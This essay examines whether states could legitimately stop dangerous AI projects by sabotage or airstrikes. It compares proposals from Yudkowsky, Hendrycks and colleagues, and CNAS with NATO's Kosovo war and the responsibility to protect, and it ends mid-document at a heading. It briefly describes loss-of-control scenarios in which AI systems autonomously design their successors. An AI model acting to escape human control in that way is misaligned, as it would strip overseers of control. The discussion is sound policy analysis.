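# Could It Be Legitimate to Stop Dangerous AI Development by Force? Lessons from Humanitarian Intervention

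## What would forcibly stopping AI development involve, and who proposes it?

Advocates of forcibly preventing AI development think states should be ready to stop an AI project in another country, without that country's consent, by sabotaging it, seizing its equipment or destroying its buildings. They have in mind a small number of very large projects that might produce systems nobody can control, or give one government overwhelming power over the rest. Force is conceivable only because these projects depend on specialized chips in large data centres, which cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

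Since 2023, proposals to stop AI development by force have come from an AI researcher who wants a worldwide ban, a group that includes a former chief executive of Google, and a Washington think tank. The proposals differ in the danger they are meant to avert and in who would have the right to act. These differences affect legitimacy at least as much as the choice of weapon does.

### Where pressure becomes force

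The mildest way to put pressure on a foreign AI project is to refuse to sell it chips, as governments already do through export controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which treats AI as a national security problem, proposes tightening these controls until states know reliably where the advanced chips are, much as they track enriched uranium. Harsher measures include trade and financial sanctions, chip seizures, covert sabotage and, at the extreme, open strikes on data centres.

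International law draws a line somewhere in the middle of that range. Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter obliges members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against other states. The drafters meant armed force. At the founding conference in San Francisco, they rejected a Brazilian proposal to add economic measures. Refusing to sell chips is therefore not a use of force, and neither are sanctions, however severe. Either may still break a trade agreement, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat the American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

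The legality of a seizure depends on where it happens. Customs officers who confiscate smuggled chips in their own port are enforcing domestic law. A navy that boards a foreign ship on the high seas needs the consent of the state whose flag the ship flies, or some other special legal ground. The UN General Assembly's 1974 list of acts of aggression includes blockading another country's ports.

Lawyers disagree most about whether covert sabotage counts as force. An airstrike clearly does, and so does a bombing by state agents, whether or not they admit to it. Many lawyers judge cyber operations by comparing their scale and effects with those of a conventional attack, and by that test code that wrecks machinery counts as force. Code that only spoils a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, may leave every machine intact, and whether it counts as force is unsettled. France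 has said it does not rule out treating an operation without physical effects as a use of force. Sabotage that does not count as force can still be unlawful as interference in the target's affairs.

A threat of force can break the rule too. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that declaring a readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if using that force would be unlawful. This matters for AI because most of the proposals are meant to work by threat, in the hope that nobody will ever have to strike.

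The Charter permits force against an unwilling state only in self-defence or with Security Council authorization. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Council has acted, and the defender must report to the Council at once. The Nicaragua judgment reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest forms of force, so a state can suffer an unlawful use of force without gaining a right to fight back. The United States rejects this distinction. Under Chapter VII, the Council may find a "threat to the peace", order sanctions, and authorize military action if it judges that sanctions would not be enough. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

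Training an AI model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading, so an attacker who wanted to rely on self-defence would have to argue that one was coming. Lawyers distinguish pre-emptive force, which is used against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive force, which is used against a danger that may develop later. The classic test for pre-emption comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many states and lawyers accept pre-emption within something like Webster's limits, though some read Article 51 literally and hold that a state must wait until it is attacked. Few accept that a state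 may use preventive force unilaterally. An expert panel that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2004 concluded that a state may act alone against an imminent attack but should take a case for preventive force to the Security Council.

Politicians often say "pre-emption" when they mean prevention, because it sounds more defensive. Writers on AI do so as well.

All of this concerns legality, meaning whether current international law permits an action. Legitimacy is a separate matter, and the word has two senses. An actor is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the moral right to do what it does, and in the sociological sense if others accept that it has that right. An actor can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Frightened governments might applaud a strike that had a weak moral case, and a state that was right about the danger might find the whole world opposed to it. Votes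 and diplomatic statements can show acceptance, but they cannot by themselves establish a moral right.

### Two dangers, and two different claims

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for using force to stop its development rests on two fears.

One risk is loss of human control. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen gradually, as governments and companies hand over decisions they can't take back, or suddenly, if someone deliberately releases a dangerous system. The route that matters most in arguments about force is what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next generation of AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They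 think that with today's safeguards, humans would by default lose control of a full-speed recursion.

The other fear is that a government keeps control of its superintelligence and is the only one to have it. That government could develop weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that would cancel out its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly" and compare the gap in power with that between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs.

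A state that uses force because it fears humans will lose control of AI can claim to protect everyone, including the people of the country it attacks. If it instead fears domination by a rival, it is protecting a balance of power that very likely benefits it. The two justifications depend on different facts. If engineers learned how to keep superintelligence reliably under control, the first would disappear, but the second would grow stronger, because an obedient system is a better tool for domination. If the United States and China built one system together and shared control of it, neither would have much reason to fear domination by the other, but the danger of losing control would remain.

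A government that makes the first claim and bombs a foreign project as a threat to humanity is also morally obliged to stop any similar project at home, an obligation that the second claim doesn't create.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately combine the two fears. They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival loses control of it or keeps control. This is a persuasive description of how a defence ministry might reason, but it is awkward as a justification, because the target could not make its project acceptable by building it well. It would have to stop, or let its rivals in to inspect.

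### A ban with airstrikes behind it

The best-known call for force came in March 2023, just after several thousand people had signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about the risks of AI for some twenty years, thought the request far too small. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky also wanted diplomats to make clear that preventing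 extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) keeps the airstrike but presents it as law enforcement. It argues that good law rests on force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", so citizens know which few bodies may use violence against them and how to avoid it. An international ban should work the same way. States would gather the chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and everyone would know beforehand what happens to a data centre outside the system.

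His example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks diplomats should tell its government, sincerely and early, that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, but would still have the site destroyed despite that risk. He rejects any first use of nuclear weapons by the enforcers, and objects that opponents have invented quotations in which he calls for "nuking" data centres.

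Yudkowsky also rejects attacks by individuals, mainly because they would not work. If an attack shut down one company, its competitors would buy its chips. Closing 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of people, he argues, but only delay everyone's death slightly. By the same logic, a government that bombed one foreign data centre while development continued elsewhere would achieve almost nothing. In his scheme, force makes sense only as the last step in enforcing a ban that already covers nearly everyone, including the states enforcing it.

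The authority he appeals to is therefore a treaty among the great powers, backed by the claim that every human life is at stake. The draft agreement from his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a permission to strike. The comparison with domestic law is weakest when it is used to justify an airstrike on a country outside the treaty, because citizens are under the state's authority whether or not they voted for the law, while a treaty binds only the states that join it. "A country outside the agreement" has broken no promise. The members also cannot give themselves a right to bomb outsiders, because Article 103 of the UN Charter puts obligations under the Charter above those of any other treaty.

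Predictability does not make force legitimate. Yudkowsky concedes that avoidable, well-advertised force can be terribly unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest. An ultimatum may spare a country a surprise without giving the sender a right to issue it. One reader replied beneath the essay that states can also use violence capriciously, and that being a state does not prove that it follows norms. That is a fair worry about a regime that the countries with the most advanced AI would enforce.

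He cites nuclear weapons as evidence that such a ban is possible. Pessimists in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building them, but for decades states kept proliferation far below those forecasts without one. The precedent gives reason to hope for restraint, but it lends less support to the airstrike, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorize its members to attack countries that stay out.

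### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect such a treaty to come first. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They think a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could check whether the other was complying. They instead describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

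No great power can tolerate a rival that has sole control of superintelligence, or one that loses control of it. Each can spy on the others' projects and disable them. A government that races for superintelligence must therefore expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds, so it has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this condition already exists, and most of their advice is about keeping it stable. They want states to make known which steps they would take and in what order, starting with espionage and moving through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary. They also advise governments to place large data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and open them to inspection so that rivals can spare ordinary commercial services. The standoff is meant to allow time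 for verification and some later agreement.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as a prediction that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence. That prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show whether the use of force is legitimate, since states also predictably spy, bribe and break treaties.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND objected that a threat to sabotage another country's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, that its pursuit of superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that sabotage can be a proportionate response.

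The legal difficulty is that the test in Article 51 is an armed attack, while "act of war" is an older and looser notion. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as "preemption" and compare it with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The abstract of the original paper uses "preventive sabotage", which is more accurate, as their own view of the timing shows. One critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion might run its course in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They replied that most projections put it at months to years, which leaves rivals plenty of time to act. That reply weakens the claim of imminence, because a danger that leaves plenty of time hardly leaves "no moment for deliberation". If Abecassis is right, the danger is closer to imminent, but the sabotage may come too late. On either timetable, the recursion would produce a capability that its owner might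 or might not use to attack.

The proposed trigger for sabotage is a further problem. Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves, but they also observe that most leading AI companies are planning to do just that. On their own evidence, a rule permitting sabotage of such work would make much of the American industry a target. One merit of their scheme is that it applies to both sides, since the original paper warns Washington that a crash programme to build superintelligence would give China reason to sabotage it.

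They add that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of sabotage is enough to deter. That may be true, but anonymity is hard to reconcile with any claim of a right to sabotage. Article 51 requires a state that defends itself to report what it has done, and an anonymous saboteur gives no reasons that others could examine or reject.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the world does not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They predict that norms will adapt, as they did to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is a prediction about what people will accept as legitimate, and it could come true without settling whether MAIM is morally legitimate. MAIM's authority rests on each state's claim to ensure its own survival, and each state judges for itself when its survival is in danger.

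### A rehearsal, and the headlines about it

The third proposal is the most cautiously worded, but it caused the most alarm. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on 27 August 2026, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. That is a lower threshold than superintelligence. The summary, which does not mention strikes, ends with nine recommendations to American policymakers. One is to rehearse, in a scenario exercise, "when and how the United States might intervene" if China came close to building AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China builds it first.

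Most press coverage overstated the report's advice. Collins (2026), in the TechRadar article *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, turned it into a command, which the full headline attributes to a "Former Obama Admin Official", Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in its monitor of AI incidents, also treats strikes as a recommendation. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, used the verb "consider", which is closer to the report's advice.

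Stokes discusses the use of force. Wilkins quotes him on how a "laggard state" might try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. The commentary *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, reports that he lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez, reports that he describes military strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. He recommends that the government rehearse the decision, and such an exercise could lead it to conclude that it should never strike.

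The recommendation can still be criticised, though on different grounds from those the headlines suggest. Planners who rehearse only "when and how" to intervene may find in a crisis that they have not considered whether the United States would have any right to do so. The arms analyst William Hartung, quoted by 华侨网, called it reckless to strike data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future, which is the standard objection to preventive force. The same commentary grants that a think-tank report is not American policy, but argues that public talk of this kind poisons the atmosphere by itself.

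CNAS also argues in its summary that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would first have to turn the technology into wealth and power and might fail. It adds that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley's, does not treat AGI as its guiding aim and may never do so. If this is right, a strike to prevent Chinese dominance would carry a serious risk of war, even though that dominance might not follow if the Chinese project succeeded.

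Yudkowsky appeals to a treaty, and Hendrycks and Khoja appeal to a right of survival that China could invoke as readily as the United States. Under the CNAS recommendation, a national government would act on its own assessment of its interests. Of the three positions, this one requires the least from anyone outside the intervening state, so it gives outsiders the least reason to accept the result.

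### Two test cases

Whether any of this could be legitimate depends heavily on the target, and two imaginary cases keep the differences in view.

In the weak-state case, a country without nuclear weapons has declined to join an AI treaty, and a project on its territory is doing what the treaty prohibits. Yudkowsky gives a mild example: if data centres were legal only in Iceland, they could produce a fatal superintelligence just as easily as data centres anywhere else. Outsiders could probably attack such a country without risking their own destruction, and the Security Council could in principle authorize the attack. The problem is that the country never agreed to the rule, and the states enforcing it may have written it to suit themselves. Yudkowsky's example of North Korea is harder because it can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

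In the great-power case, which MAIM and the CNAS exercise address, the target is a frontier AI project in the United States or China. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Both also have a veto in the Security Council, so the Council will never authorize force against either of them. The danger is also likely to arise there first. Hendrycks and Khoja cite critics who say the two countries are only months apart in AI capabilities and well placed to race. Lawful force is therefore easier to imagine against other states, which are less likely to build superintelligence.

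The weak-state case resembles humanitarian intervention, which is the use of force in another state, without its consent, to stop grave harm to people there. Defenders of humanitarian intervention have argued for decades that outsiders may override sovereignty, a state's right to run its own affairs, when a government is causing a catastrophe or will not prevent one. Advocates of force against AI projects make the same argument about a catastrophe caused by AI. In both debates the attacker has suffered no armed attack, so self-defence is at best a strained justification, and the only other lawful route, authorisation by the UN Security Council, can be vetoed.

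Intervening to prevent a loss of control over AI resembles humanitarian intervention more closely than intervening to prevent a rival's dominance does. A state that fears a loss of control says it is acting for others, including the target's population, as humanitarian interveners do. A state that fears a rival's dominance is closer to waging preventive war, even if it uses humanitarian language. In both cases, nobody can yet point to victims of a superintelligence, whereas humanitarian interveners have usually been able to point to people already killed or driven from their homes.

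Governments may be unable to get legal authorization to use force even when the victims are in plain sight. In March 1999, NATO governments concluded that Russia and China would block any UN Security Council resolution authorizing force over Kosovo, and had to decide whether to bomb Yugoslavia without one.

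## What did the Kosovo war show about force that is illegal but called legitimate?

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, beginning on 24 March 1999. No government had asked the Security Council to vote on authorizing the campaign, so Russia and China never cast their expected vetoes. The following year, an independent commission called the war "illegal but legitimate", a phrase that defenders of unauthorized force have relied on since.

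### From repression to Resolution 1244

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which with Montenegro made up what remained of Yugoslavia. Most people in Kosovo were ethnic Albanians. By 1990 Slobodan Milošević, then president of Serbia, had stripped the province of its autonomy. In 1998 Serbian police and the Yugoslav army responded to attacks by the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian guerrilla force, with a campaign that also targeted civilians.

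The Security Council adopted three resolutions on Kosovo under Chapter VII in 1998. In March it imposed an arms embargo. In September, in Resolution 1199, it found a threat to the peace, demanded a ceasefire and warned of an "impending humanitarian catastrophe". The UN Secretary-General estimated that the fighting had driven 230,000 people from their homes. The vote was 14 to none, with China abstaining (*Security Council Demands All Parties End Hostilities and Maintain a Ceasefire*, United Nations, 1998). NATO then threatened air strikes, and Milošević agreed to pull back his forces and admit international monitors. The Council endorsed that agreement in October, with Russia and China abstaining.

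The agreement soon broke down. *The Kosovo Crisis*, a legal case study of the war by Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, describes how the guerrillas stepped up their attacks as Yugoslav troops withdrew, and the troops then came back with tanks and heavy artillery. On 15 January 1999 Yugoslav forces killed 45 people in the village of Račak. Peace talks at Rambouillet, near Paris, failed when the Yugoslav delegation refused to sign the settlement. On 17 March, a week before the bombing, the Secretary-General reported 211,000 displaced people inside Kosovo and another 25,000 in Montenegro.

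Killings and displacement rose steeply once the bombing began. In *The Kosovo Report* (2000), the Independent International Commission on Kosovo estimated that about 863,000 civilians left Kosovo between 24 March and 19 June, most of them under duress, and that another 590,000 lost their homes but stayed in the province. It estimated that around 10,000 people were killed in those months, the great majority of them Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by NATO's bombs.

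NATO's defenders cite these figures as evidence of what Milošević was capable of, while its critics cite them as evidence of what the bombing set off. Russia's representative, Sergey Lavrov, had predicted in the UN Security Council on 24 March that unilateral force would have "truly devastating humanitarian consequences". The Commission concluded that NATO did not provoke the attacks on civilians but "created an environment that made such an operation feasible". The monitors had left on 19 March, partly because the bombing was coming. NATO's pilots flew at 15,000 feet, where they were fairly safe but could do little about soldiers going from house to house. Several NATO governments had expected the campaign to last a few days.

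The war ended after Milošević accepted a peace plan drawn up by the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia. NATO stopped bombing on 10 June. The same day, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1244, which placed Kosovo under UN administration and authorized an international force to keep order there. The resolution neither condemned nor approved the bombing. Most of the refugees returned within weeks, and much of Kosovo's Serb minority then fled.

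### Twelve votes to three

Two days into the campaign, Russia, Belarus and India proposed a resolution that called the bombing a "flagrant violation" of the UN Charter and demanded an immediate halt. The Security Council rejected it by 12 votes to 3, with no abstentions (*Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force*, United Nations, 1999). Only China and Namibia joined Russia in voting for it. Because the United States, Britain and France each had a veto, the draft would have failed even if the other members had abstained. Yet seven of the twelve votes against it came from countries outside NATO: Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, the Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia (Miller, 1999). *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses* (Miller, 1999) reported that the size of the defeat surprised many diplomats.

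The explanations that governments gave for their votes do not support some lawyers' reading of the result as approval after the fact. Slovenia's representative complained that Russia's draft ignored Yugoslavia's defiance of earlier resolutions, and said he would have preferred the Council to authorize the war. Argentina's representative would not accept a text that left out the humanitarian situation. Argentina and Brazil belonged to the Rio Group of Latin American states, which had issued a statement the day before the vote regretting the use of force "in contravention of" the Charter. Both governments seem to have thought that the bombing was unlawful but that Russia's draft was the wrong response to it.

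Franchini and Tzanakopoulos call the Council's failure to condemn a "non-event", because the Council had decided nothing. Even the British lawyer Greenwood (2002), who defended the war's legality, wrote that "non-condemnation is not the same as authorization". Resolution 1244 doesn't necessarily show approval either. The Council had to deal with the situation in Kosovo in June, however it had come about, and it could have praised NATO if it had wanted to. In 1992 it had commended a group of West African states for their efforts to restore peace in Liberia, where they had intervened without its permission.

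### The Commission's verdict

The Swedish prime minister had set up the Commission in 1999, chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham. It judged the war illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomatic options had run out and the intervention freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. This is legitimacy in the normative sense, and the second reason for it depends on how the war turned out.

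The Commission also proposed conditions for future cases, three of which set a threshold. First, there must be severe and sustained violations of human rights, or a state collapse that exposes civilians to great suffering. Second, the overriding aim must be to protect the victims. Third, the method must offer a reasonable prospect of ending the catastrophe quickly while sparing civilians. Further conditions include a serious attempt at a peaceful solution, collective support, stricter observance of the laws of war than usual, no territorial or economic aims, and no censure from a principal organ of the UN. The Commission wanted the General Assembly to adopt such a framework.

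NATO does not meet these standards especially well. High-altitude bombing was a poor way to protect villagers. The Commission's finding that diplomacy had been given every chance is hard to reconcile with its own account of the negotiations. It thought diplomacy had its best chance before 1998 and was later marked by "confusion and mixed signals". The strongest part of the verdict is the outcome, since Kosovo's Albanians went home and Milošević's forces left.

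### A thin red line, or a large breach

NATO never settled on a legal argument of its own. In its official account, it lists several considerations, including Yugoslavia's defiance of the Council, the risk of a humanitarian disaster and the unlikelihood of a further resolution, and asserts that together they were a sufficient legal basis. France relied chiefly on existing Council resolutions. None of them contained the phrase "all necessary means", which the Council normally uses to authorize force, and Russia and China had said at the time that the resolutions did not authorize it. Yugoslavia's conduct did not give other states legal permission to use force either. Schreuer (1999), in *Is there a Legal Basis for the NATO Intervention in Kosovo?*, regarded the atrocities as crimes against humanity that sovereignty could not protect, but treated the right of other states to respond with force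 as a separate question.

Most international lawyers concluded that the war was illegal, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. Bruno Simma, a German lawyer who later became a judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote that "only a thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality. NATO had kept as close as it could to the Security Council's resolutions and had tried to act alone as little as possible. Simma accepted that states might sometimes have overwhelming moral reasons to break the law, but only as a last resort and without turning the exception into a policy.

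Antonio Cassese, then a judge at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, thought this far too complacent. In *Ex iniuria ius oritur* (roughly, "law arises from wrong"), Cassese (1999) argued that the breach was large. States that had previously broken the ban on force had at least claimed self-defence, however dishonestly, but NATO's members offered no justification based on the UN Charter. He also doubted that Kosovo would remain an exception, because powerful states that had broken the rule once without punishment would be tempted to do it again.

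Yet Cassese believed the war was morally justified, and he looked for a way to bring the law into line. Customary international law develops from what states do, when they do it in the belief that the law allows or requires it. The first state to act on a new customary rule therefore often breaks the old one. Kosovo might be the start of a narrow new exception to the ban on force, comparable to self-defence, and he set out six conditions for it:

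- a government is committing or conniving at crimes against humanity that cost hundreds or thousands of lives, or has collapsed and cannot stop them;
- it has refused to cooperate with the UN or has turned away outside help;
- disagreement among the permanent members has paralysed the Security Council;
- peaceful means have failed;
- a group of states acts, not a single dominant power with its clients, and most UN members support it or at least do not oppose it;
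- the force is proportionate and ends once the atrocities end.

For a rule like this to develop, governments had to say that NATO had acted lawfully, and most of those that took part would not. The German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, told parliament in October 1998 that NATO's decision "must not become a precedent". France called the circumstances exceptional. Only Belgium and Britain clearly claimed a legal right of humanitarian intervention, and the Netherlands came close. Within months Cassese himself wrote that it was premature to speak of a new rule.

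Simma's position depends on Kosovo remaining a one-off, which is also hard to guarantee. The British lawyer Vaughan Lowe warned that if NATO could call its war unique, other states would call theirs unique too. Russia in effect did so when it cited Kosovo to defend its actions in Crimea in 2014. Sometimes governments barely make a legal case. Just Security's *On the Principle of Non-Use of Force in Current International Law* finds no serious attempt at one in the American statement to the UN Security Council on the 2018 air strikes against Syria.

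### Belgium's plea of necessity

Belgium, one of ten NATO members that Yugoslavia sued in April 1999, made the most developed legal defence of the war. On 10 May its counsel, Rusen Ergec, told the International Court of Justice that the Council's resolutions were an "unchallengeable basis" for the intervention. He also argued that Article 2(4) refers to force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence", and that NATO threatened neither. He said NATO was protecting rights, such as the right to life and freedom from torture, that belong to *jus cogens*, the small set of rules from which no state may depart. As precedents, he cited India's intervention in East Pakistan in 1971, Tanzania's in Uganda and Vietnam's in Cambodia.

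Each step is open to objection. The Charter's drafters added the words about territory and independence to reassure small states, and most lawyers do not read them as a loophole. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos point out that the interveners in the cases Ergec cited had relied on self-defence. An absolute ban on torture does not by itself give other states a right to bomb a state that practises it.

Belgium's other argument was necessity, in which a state admits that it has broken a rule but argues that an emergency excuses it. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, set out strict conditions for this plea, closely following a draft that already existed in 1999. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the target state or of the international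 community. A state that helped to create the emergency cannot use the plea. Belgium argued that the values NATO was protecting ranked above the rule it was breaking.

The main obstacle to a plea of necessity is that it cannot excuse the breach of a *jus cogens* rule, and the Commission's standard example of such a rule is the ban on aggression. Nor can it excuse serious damage to another state's essential interests, which bombing a country for eleven weeks plainly causes. The Charter already provides for emergencies through self-defence, and a general plea of necessity would let states avoid the limits on self-defence. Belgium could answer that there were *jus cogens* rules on both sides. Some lawyers also hold that the absolute rule covers only aggression, not every lesser use of force, which might leave room for a brief, limited operation such as sabotage more than for a campaign like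 NATO's.

No court has resolved the matter. On 12 May, Belgium's counsel told the International Court of Justice that Yugoslavia's lawyer, Ian Brownlie, had said "not one word" about necessity. In June the judges said they were "profoundly concerned" but declined to order a halt to the bombing because they lacked jurisdiction. They never ruled on the merits.

A government that attacked an AI project might find the plea of necessity attractive because it doesn't require the government to have been attacked first, but the government would still have to show an imminent peril. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. It ruled against Hungary because the ecological harm Hungary feared was too uncertain. Yudkowsky believes that superintelligence built with anything like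 current methods would kill everyone, so he could perhaps claim such certainty. A government that put the risk at 10 per cent could not, even though it might consider that enough reason to act.

### Who decides?

In the spring of 1999 Cassese saw no strong opposition to the war among most UN members, but that view soon became hard to maintain. In September the foreign ministers of the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected the "so-called right of humanitarian intervention" as having no basis in the Charter or in international law. Their heads of state and government repeated the rejection at Havana in April 2000. This counts heavily against the doctrine's sociological legitimacy, because these governments made up about two thirds of the UN's membership. Some of them had an obvious interest in preventing outside interference while they mistreated their own people.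 Many also represented former colonies and had good reason to expect that other states would use such a right against them and that they would seldom use it themselves.

Whatever the objectors' motives, every list of conditions for legitimate force leaves open who decides whether a case meets them. If each state decides for itself, Franchini and Tzanakopoulos argue, the result is again an unregulated right to go to war. Giving the decision to the Security Council brings back the veto, and giving it to a regional alliance makes the alliance the judge of its own case. Mary Robinson, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, complained during the campaign that NATO "remains the sole judge" of what it could bomb.

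NATO's decision needed the consent of all 19 members, and Greece refused to take part and openly considered blocking the campaign. Having to persuade 18 other governments is a real check, and a stronger one than the United States would face if it struck a Chinese data centre alone. But the 19 were allies, and none of them represented the people being bombed. Authorization means permission from a body other than the attacker, and here the same governments gave the permission and supplied the aircraft. A second commission took up the problem in 2001 and found no better body to authorize force than the Security Council.

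### When the catastrophe never comes

The Kosovo war was partly preventive. The Security Council had warned of an *impending* catastrophe, and most of the killing came after the bombing began. But people who feared the worst in March 1999 were extrapolating from what the same forces had already done at Račak and elsewhere, and an AI project has no such record.

Such a project does not meet the Commission's threshold for force, and Cassese expressly ruled out force in a crisis that is "slowly unfolding" and still leaves room for diplomacy. Advocates of force can reply that these conditions were written with massacres in mind. Outsiders who wait for the first killings in a massacre may still save most of the victims, but if they wait for the first deaths from an uncontrolled superintelligence, they may be too late to save anyone, including themselves. This is a serious argument, but it cannot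 rely on Kosovo, where the case for force was persuasive because people could already see the harm.

The remaining conditions are easier to meet in the weak-state case. The Council could declare the project a threat to the peace and demand that it stop, as it did over Kosovo, and the members of an AI treaty could then act as a group. In the great-power case, the Council would always be deadlocked, so requiring deadlock would rule nothing out. Cassese also warned that force that offended a permanent member could lead to an extremely dangerous war. If the sabotage were anonymous, as Hendrycks and colleagues envisage, it would be impossible to tell whether a group or a single power had acted.

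Other states' acceptance afterwards might make up for missing authorization, but they would have far less evidence to judge by after a successful strike on an AI project than they had after Kosovo. Whatever acceptance NATO won depended on visible events: the refugees went home, investigators dug up mass graves, and the UN tribunal indicted Milošević. Even so, people still argue about what would have happened without the bombing. After a strike on an AI project, everyone would see the dead technicians and the ruined data centre, but the absence of a superintelligence would not show that the strike had prevented a disaster. The project might have failed anyway or turned out to be safe.

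Investigators might recover records showing that the engineers had ignored warnings or were about to let AI systems design their own successors. Those records could hardly show what the resulting system would have done. A near-disaster at a similar project elsewhere would be more convincing, but no attacker could count on one.

Governments might still approve of the strike, out of relief or loyalty to the attacker. In the weak-state case, the Council could explicitly endorse it, which it never did for NATO, and that would greatly strengthen the attacker's legal position. It would strengthen the moral case less, because the Council would be relying on much the same uncertain evidence that the attacker had beforehand. Routinely approving strikes afterwards would also encourage states to strike before seeking approval. If reviewers can judge the decision only on what the attacker knew when it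 acted, the attacker could show them that evidence before striking, provided there was time, and Hendrycks and Khoja's timetable would leave plenty.

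## What does the responsibility to protect allow, and could it cover dangerous AI?

NATO used force over Kosovo without the Security Council's permission. Five years earlier, the Council could have authorized force in Rwanda but refused. Extremists from the Hutu majority killed some 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi. UN troops were in the country at the time, and UN officials and some permanent members of the Council knew that people linked to the government were planning genocide.

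In September 1999 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, said the Council had failed in both cases and challenged governments to find common ground. A year later he asked those who saw humanitarian intervention as an assault on sovereignty "how should we respond to a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica". Serb forces had massacred thousands of people in Srebrenica, a Bosnian town in a UN "safe area".

The Canadian government responded by setting up a commission of twelve, led by Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun. Earlier debate had been about whether outsiders have a right to intervene, but the commission's report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, 2001), started from what a government owes its own people. The commissioners argued that each state must protect its population from avoidable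 catastrophe, and that if it is unwilling or unable to do so, the responsibility passes to other states. Most of their recommendations concerned prevention, diplomacy and rebuilding. They reserved military force for extreme cases and proposed six tests for using it.

### Six tests for military action

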